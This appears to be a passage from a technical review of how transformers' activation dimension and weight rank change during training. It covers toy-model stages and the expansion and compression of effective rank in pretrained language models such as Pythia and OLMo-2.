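*Focus and Dilution* describes stages that should change the dimension of the activations themselves. The data come from a Markov chain in which the next token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random according to fixed frequencies. In the experiments, the four tokens have frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%. The network has one softmax attention layer, with no feed-forward block or residual connection.

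In the first stage, the embeddings of all four tokens line up along one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The network predicts those frequencies in every context, which gives a loss of about 0.73 nats, compared with 1.39 for uniform guessing. As in the moving-window sum, the vectors are nearly parallel because the network isn't yet using the differences between contexts.

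Attention then grows and concentrates on the most common token. This concentration is the "focus" of the title. Next, the embeddings of the common and rare tokens move in opposite directions along the same line, which weakens, or dilutes, the focus. The rarer tokens' embeddings grow in a second direction only after this, and a similar cycle begins for the next most common token.

Each attention output in this network is a weighted average of embeddings, so the activations can't span more dimensions than the embeddings do. Once the embeddings have lined up, the effective dimension should be about 1, and it should rise to 2 when the embeddings grow along the second direction. The best evidence for this rise is the length of the component of the rare tokens' embeddings perpendicular to the most common token's embedding, which first grows substantially in the fourth stage. The paper's principal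 component plots are harder to interpret because they combine embeddings from all training steps.

The second direction depends on differences between the rare tokens. If their frequencies are exactly equal, there is a point in the theory where nothing pushes the embeddings off their common line. A small difference δ in frequency creates a push that grows at a rate proportional to δ, so halving the difference should roughly double the time before the second direction appears. The proof of this step uses only three tokens.

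The other proofs assume very small starting weights, gradient flow, very long contexts and this particular kind of Markov chain. They describe the behaviour near successive saddles, but the path from the first saddle to the second and the repetition of the cycle were observed in experiments, not proved. The same small network also showed focus, dilution and shrinking embeddings on two collections of real text, WikiText and TinyStories. That comparison followed only six tokens in each collection, and the embeddings of even the most common tokens sometimes shrank.

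### A curve for counting characters

In these examples, researchers inferred most of the change in dimension from attention or embeddings. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) tracked a particular internal quantity as it formed in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in artificial text with a fixed line width. If a line holds 40 characters and 36 are already used, a five-letter word must go on the next line. The network therefore needs a count of the characters already on the line, although its input consists of tokens.

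Large language models also keep such a count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it along curves that occupy only a few dimensions. Attention heads twist these curves to estimate how much room is left on the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that the average activations for successive counts in Llama-3.1-8B form a helix-like shape. As the count increases, the activations rotate in the plane of two principal components and rise almost steadily along a third.

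In Chaudhari's network, the character counts lie in order along a one-dimensional curve. The curve emerges in a phase change, at the same time as the network begins to predict line breaks accurately. Like the helix, such a curve can bend through several directions, so its appearance could raise the effective dimension by more than one.

At different points in training, Chaudhari also removed the subspace that carries the count. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing the subspace increased the loss by larger amounts and made the network less likely to predict a line break. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because it shows the predictions come to depend on the subspace as the geometry develops.

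The weights changed as expected for a network leaving a saddle. The updates to the attention weights had low rank, and for a time the loss curved downwards in one direction. Smaller starting weights also slowed the transition, which matches the theory. The saddle might not have been the only cause of the delay, since the network might also have needed to learn its tokens' lengths before it could add those lengths up.

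### Changes in weights that grow in rank

In an earlier paper, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) tied steps in the loss directly to the rank of weight changes. They considered transformers with diagonal attention matrices and trained only these matrices, using gradient flow from starting weights of size α. The network then depends on products of pairs of weights, as in the S-curve example, and the rank of each product matrix is the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal.

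They proved that as α approaches zero, training divides into stages. Each stage is a plateau of length proportional to ln(1/α), followed by a much shorter drop in loss. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 would therefore double the length of the plateaus. At most one new entry becomes active per stage, so the rank of the key-query or value-output product rises by at most one, in a single head.

The theorem allows many layers, softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, as long as their activation functions are smooth. It assumes that no two entries become active at the same time, which rules out ties between equally useful components. Each plateau must lie at a strict minimum for the weights already active, and small disturbances must not change where a drop leads. Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy can violate the strict-minimum condition, because the loss may keep falling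 as the weights grow without limit. In data such as Mess3, every token always has a positive probability, so the ideal scores are finite and this problem need not arise.

Their experiments used ordinary matrices, the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy, and trained all layers. They trained vision transformers to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103. They compared each head's key-query and value-output products with their initial values, and measured the difference by its stable rank:

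$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. The stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. The growth was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights led to changes of lower rank.

A gradual rise in stable rank is a weaker finding than the discrete stages in the theorem. If a weight change gains singular values of 4, 2 and 1 one after another, its ordinary rank rises from 1 to 2 to 3, but its stable rank rises only from 1 to 1.25 to 1.31. A gradual rise in stable rank could therefore come from discrete steps or from many directions growing at the same time.

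Later work has removed some of the theorem's assumptions, but never all of them together. Zhang and colleagues analyse full key and query vectors, but in a model without a softmax or feed-forward block. *Focus and Dilution* analyses full matrices with softmax and cross-entropy, but only for one head and one kind of data. Yüksel and colleagues explain how several softmax heads influence one another, but in a simplified regression problem. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that finding exact accounts of this kind for the nonlinear networks used in practice remains an open problem.

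### Weight rank and activation dimension can move separately

The rank of a weight change doesn't determine the dimension of the activations. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the input varies equally in 100 directions. Let I be the identity matrix and P the matrix that keeps only the first direction and sets the others to zero.

| W before | W after | Rank of the change | Effective dimension before | Effective dimension after |
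|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | I + 49P | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| I + 49P | I | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| I | 2I | 100 | 95 | 95 |

In the first row, the change stretches one direction by a factor of fifty. That direction now has a variance of 2,500 and the other 99 have a combined variance of 99, so one component accounts for 96% of the total. The change in the second row is the reverse. In the third row, every direction doubles in length, so the shares of variance stay the same.

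Changes to keys and queries have an even less direct effect, because they determine which positions a head attends to. A rank-one change could shift attention from a uniform average over many tokens to a single token. The head's output would then vary with that token, possibly in many directions.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that attention models can stay on a low-dimensional surface in weight space while they learn a class of tasks that includes multi-step reasoning. The dimension of that surface, like that of a training trajectory, is not the number of directions that the activations use.

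### Steps in training loss and grokking

Sudden improvement late in training is often called grokking. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples almost perfectly while still failing on new ones. Much later, and often abruptly, it begins to get the new ones right. As Levine notes, this differs from the staircase, in which the training loss itself falls in steps.

Addition modulo 17 has 17² = 289 possible questions. A network that trains on 100 of them could memorise those answers long before it learned a rule for the other 189. Gopalani and Hu generate new examples of the moving-window sum at every step, so training and test loss are practically the same. This rules out grokking, a late jump in test performance when training loss is already low. On modular addition, the network that Kunin and colleagues studied reduced its training loss one wave at a time, while Levine uses a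 transformer trained on the same kind of task as an example of grokking.

Limited training data can also reduce the number of useful stages. When Yüksel and colleagues used fewer training sequences, the network with the best loss on held-out sequences had learned only the most important attention patterns. With 600 sequences, the network gave little attention to the third group even after it had begun to fit noise in the data. Training longer then worsened predictions on new sequences, whereas in grokking it eventually improves them.

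The late rise in dimension with noisy tokens resembles the staircase more than grokking, because the added directions lower the training loss. But that rise was gradual, unlike the drops studied here.

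## Language models during pretraining

Nobody can calculate in advance how many dimensions a language model needs, because the hidden process behind text is unknown. Measurements therefore can't be compared with a predicted number, such as the 10 or 242 dimensions in the five-factor case. Space is also tighter in a language model. The ideal scores in the five-factor network needed only 12 of the 120 available dimensions, while a typical open language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand numbers in its residual stream. Researchers can still track how the number of dimensions changes during training.

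### Effective rank falls, rises and falls again

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks two families of open models. The OLMo-2 models had 1 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model and kept only the last layer's vector for the final token. They then calculated the effective rank of these vectors, which they call RankMe.

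The training loss fell almost steadily, but Li and colleagues found that the effective rank went through three phases. It dropped quickly at first ("warmup"), then grew two- to threefold ("entropy-seeking") and later fell again ("compression-seeking"). They found the same sequence in earlier layers, and it persisted when they changed the text, the number of passages or the passage length.

The pattern is less regular than the three names suggest. Li and colleagues note that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may go through further rises and falls late in training. In a fine-tuning experiment, they also say that the effective rank of the 1-billion-parameter model increases with more pretraining, which doesn't fit a long final contraction.

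In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) saw the number of dimensions rise and then fall in models with 254 million parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. They don't describe an initial drop, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, so a short drop could have ended before the first checkpoint.

### How much of the first fall comes from the learning rate?

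The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step. Training usually begins with tiny steps that grow over a warm-up period, and the first fall in effective rank coincides with this period. But a collapse doesn't require a warm-up. The small transformers that Gopalani and Hu trained on algorithmic tasks developed nearly parallel hidden states at a constant learning rate, and Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model with a fixed learning rate.

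Gopalani and Hu found the same near-parallel vectors early in the training of language models. They gave 100 science questions to Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and each model generated eight tokens per question. The average cosine similarity between the last layer's vectors for these tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. Repeated tokens could themselves make the vectors more alike, but the results were similar when the models sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities.

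In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the average cosine between the vectors fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600. Li and colleagues show repetitive text from the same model at step 1,000 and take it as typical of the warm-up phase, so the vectors stopped being nearly parallel before the repetition ended.

As on the small-task plateaus, a high cosine doesn't imply a low effective rank. Both changes may still occur because the model has so far learned little except how common each token is.

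The warm-up could still affect how deep the fall is and how long it lasts. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with warm-ups of different lengths and checking whether the lowest point moves. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with different settings for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, but the warm-up always took 10% of training.

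They did vary how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. Models that finished at 10% of the peak rate had a lower effective rank in their last-layer activations than models whose rate fell to zero. If the same holds within a single run, the usual decay of the learning rate should raise the effective rank late in training, so the decay is unlikely to explain the final fall in effective rank.

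### Short phrases first, rarer knowledge later

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup method. The method finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed that run in the data. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the matching run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so the method mostly captures short phrases.

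The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and those of the lookup method increased while the effective rank rose. The correlation peaked towards the end of this expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of its improvement came during the contraction.

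Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and longer-range dependencies during the contraction. The claim about short phrases is plausible, because common phrases offer a large and easy reduction in loss, much as separate beliefs do in the noisy five-factor data. The claim about longer-range dependencies is less certain, because a trivia question is often only a sentence long, and answering it may depend more on having learned a rare fact than on combining distant tokens. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

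They also report that SciQ accuracy is higher at checkpoints with a lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 depending on the model. But accuracy rises during both phases, while the effective rank rises during the expansion and falls during the contraction. The sign of the overall correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase, and is little evidence of whether a lower effective rank helps.

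In another experiment, they removed or kept only the leading principal components of the finished models' representations and measured SciQ accuracy again.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 components | With only the top 10 | With only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
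| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% of them right. The ten highest-variance directions are neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. In the five-factor network, by contrast, each factor's highest-variance directions contained its belief. For language models, an effective dimension at a 95% threshold could therefore leave out directions that matter a great deal.

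### How effective rank can fall while the loss improves

The toy model may explain the late contraction. It maps each input linearly to a few features, then computes a score for every class, with classes standing in for tokens. Like a language model, it uses a softmax and is trained with cross-entropy loss.

The model first learns to separate the common classes. Its feature directions then grow, which raises the effective rank. When it later begins to separate the rare classes, it has no unused directions left, so it encodes most of the new information along the direction that is already largest, and the effective rank then falls.

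Li and colleagues found that this late fall occurs only when some classes are more common than others and there are fewer feature dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models. When they removed either one, only growth followed the initial phase. The late fall also disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error.

Part of their explanation is that each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the feature matrix grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

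$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = g_i\,\sigma_i .$$

This resembles the early part of the S-curve for two multiplied weights. But the effective rank falls only if the largest singular values grow by a larger percentage than the others. If every $g_i$ were the same, the shares of variance would never change.

Effective rank can fall without any direction shrinking, and this also applies to the early fall in the five-factor network. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions, so the effective rank is 100. If the variance in ten of those directions grows tenfold and the rest stay the same, the effective rank drops to about 57. Li and colleagues write that the final phase contracts some directions in language models, but effective rank alone can't distinguish contraction from uneven growth.

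The five-factor network is consistent with the toy model. All 432 of its tokens are equally common, so the toy model predicts no late contraction, and the network's dimension does level off. This is only suggestive, because the ideal scores also fit comfortably into the available width.

A better test would use a network too narrow for all the ideal scores and train it on hidden processes that spend most of their time in one state, which makes some tokens much more common than others. If the explanation is right, the effective rank should eventually fall in this network but not in one of the same width trained on equally common tokens.

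### Models with the same loss can have different ranks

If models add dimensions because better prediction requires them, models with lower loss might have a higher effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues tested a version of this idea for the output matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token. They trained models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

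They calculate effective rank from singular values instead of variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so their numbers are not comparable with RankMe's. For singular values of 4, 2 and 1, their definition gives an effective rank of 2.6, while using the squares gives 1.95.

Lower loss usually went with a higher effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among the models with 28 million parameters, those with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 ranged from 10% to 80%.

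The training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at a medium batch size. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models predicted best with weak weight decay. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many rows of the output matrix in similar directions.

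Models trained on more data had lower loss and higher rank, but they were also trained with larger batches, up to 512 sequences for 128 billion tokens compared with 32 for 8 billion. The extra data could have lowered the loss while the larger batches raised the rank, which would make loss and rank correlated even if neither affected the other.

Some researchers had blamed low rank for the way small Pythia models get worse late in training. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss does rise as the rank of the output matrix drops sharply. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with nearly the same design, neither change occurred. When they used a smaller batch and less data, the rank fell much further, but the loss still didn't rise. Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the problem, although Kulkarni and colleagues never changed the rank directly while holding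 the other settings fixed.

A low effective rank had one clear drawback. Some of the smallest models had a very low rank and a good loss, but their loss rose sharply when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, possibly because rounding destroyed useful information in the small singular values.

These results don't carry over directly to activations. The effective rank of the last layer's activations varied much less between models, showed little relation to that of the output matrix, and didn't predict performance reliably either. Kulkarni and colleagues also reverse the findings of Li and colleagues in their summary, mistakenly linking low rank with memorising short phrases and high rank with longer-range dependencies.

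Cheng and colleagues trained one model on logical derivations and another on sequences of matching brackets before training both on text. Both ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.074. The model that began with logic had distinctively lower-rank activations, yet averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the other. A model without this earlier training had a perplexity of 11.183 and averaged 77.3%. Models with the same loss can therefore use different numbers of directions, and the one that uses fewer can be more capable.

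### Compression as a loss of information

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) describe most of pretraining as slow compression. They measured how much information a model's activations carry about the input tokens and about the tokens that follow. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, the information about the following tokens first increased. Then, as the loss began to level off, the models gradually lost information about the input. The ratio between the two amounts moved closer to 1, which the researchers treat as optimal because every bit the model keeps about the input then helps predict what comes next.

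This broadly agrees with the expansion and contraction that Li and colleagues found, but information and dimension are different quantities. Three simple arrangements of activations show how much the two can differ.

| Arrangement of the activations | Effective rank | Information about the token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally common tokens, at opposite ends of a line | 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 equally common tokens, evenly spaced around a circle | 2 | 4.6 |
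| Random vectors in 100 directions, whatever the token | 100 | 0 |

To estimate the information, Conklin and colleagues first scale every activation to length one. They then choose random reference points on the sphere and assign each activation to these points in proportions that depend on the angles between them. If the average assignment is spread evenly over the points, the activations point in many directions and the entropy is high. They repeat the calculation for each token separately and subtract the average of those entropies from the total:

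$$I(\text{token};\,\text{activation}) = H(\text{activation}) - H(\text{activation} \mid \text{token}).$$

They do this in every layer and average the results. The method ignores length and doesn't centre the activations, so a large shared vector would lower the total entropy, although it has no effect on the effective rank. The reference points also limit the precision. The estimate for the 100 tokens on a circle would be lower than the exact value in the table, because neighbouring tokens get almost the same assignment.

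The formula shows how this quantity can fall without the model forgetting anything. Early in training, a model may give the word "bank" nearly the same vector in every context. If it later learns to distinguish river banks from banks that lend money, the vectors for "bank" spread out and the second entropy rises. The measured information about the token then falls, even though the activations carry more information about the context.

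Conklin and colleagues partly address this by repeating the measurement for runs of two, three and four tokens. They again found expansion followed by compression, but for the longer runs the models lost information about both the input and the following tokens. They couldn't measure runs longer than four tokens, because most of these occur too rarely. Some of the apparent loss could therefore be a shift towards longer contexts. Their comparison of 47 finished models fits this idea, since in the better models a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about short contexts.

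The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was an exception. After the expansion, it oscillated and slowly moved away from the optimal ratio. Conklin and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain size to compress its data well. Li and colleagues found that the same model's effective rank increased with more pretraining, so both measurements suggest that it doesn't follow a simple path from expansion to compression.

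### Hidden-process beliefs inside a pretrained model

Researchers can test a pretrained model on a known hidden process by putting sequences from that process in the prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B long sequences from hidden Markov models. The model has 28 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. They didn't train it on these sequences, so it had to infer the pattern from the prompt alone.

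They found the principal components of the activations for one process, then fitted a linear probe to only the leading components. This avoids the near-zero-variance directions that the original Mess3 probe relied on. For a process with three states, nine components were enough to recover the correct beliefs well in the first few layers and in layers 20 to 26. With 243 components, recovery was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. The probe's output formed a fractal like the one in small networks, but with visible noise.

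These numbers are not effective dimensions. Beliefs about the state of a three-state process vary in two dimensions, no matter how many components a probe needs to read them. If other quantities account for more variance, the beliefs can be spread over many components or appear only in later ones. The leading components also depend on the prompts. When every prompt comes from the same small process, much of the variation may reflect the beliefs, but science questions differ in many other ways. This may be why a few leading components were so informative here but useless for SciQ.

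To test whether the model uses these directions, Dai and colleagues replaced the leading eight components with those from another sequence. In two processes with four states each, the predictions shifted towards those implied by the other sequence's belief. In one of them, where the state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, this didn't work in layers 0 to 2, even though the belief could already be decoded there with a probe. Replacing the entire activation in those layers also failed, so the model doesn't base its predictions on the early layers' copy of the belief at that position.

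In OLMo-2 1B, a probe recovered the beliefs accurately, but replacing the whole activation with one from another sequence didn't produce the expected predictions at any layer. At the end of the last layer, this replacement gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence. The failure there suggests that the model, which predicts these processes poorly, doesn't make good use of the beliefs the probe recovered.

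A pretrained model and a small network trained on one process can therefore both represent beliefs in strong linear directions that affect their output. But as in Mess3, these examples have as many tokens as states, so a probe usually can't distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities.

The learning problem also differs, because a small network can store the rules of its one process in its weights, while Qwen3-1.7B has to estimate them from each prompt. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen's predictions depended most clearly on a representation of the last few tokens, weighted in a way that adapts to the prompt. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process, and its output closely matched that of a fixed linear rule applied to the last eight tokens. Both models may thus approximate the belief from recent tokens instead of updating it exactly at every step.

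The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B use only the finished model, so they can't show when these directions appeared during pretraining. Giving the same prompts to successive Pythia checkpoints could show whether beliefs become readable during the expansion or only later. It would also make it possible to compare the text model's three phases with a process whose belief dimension is known.
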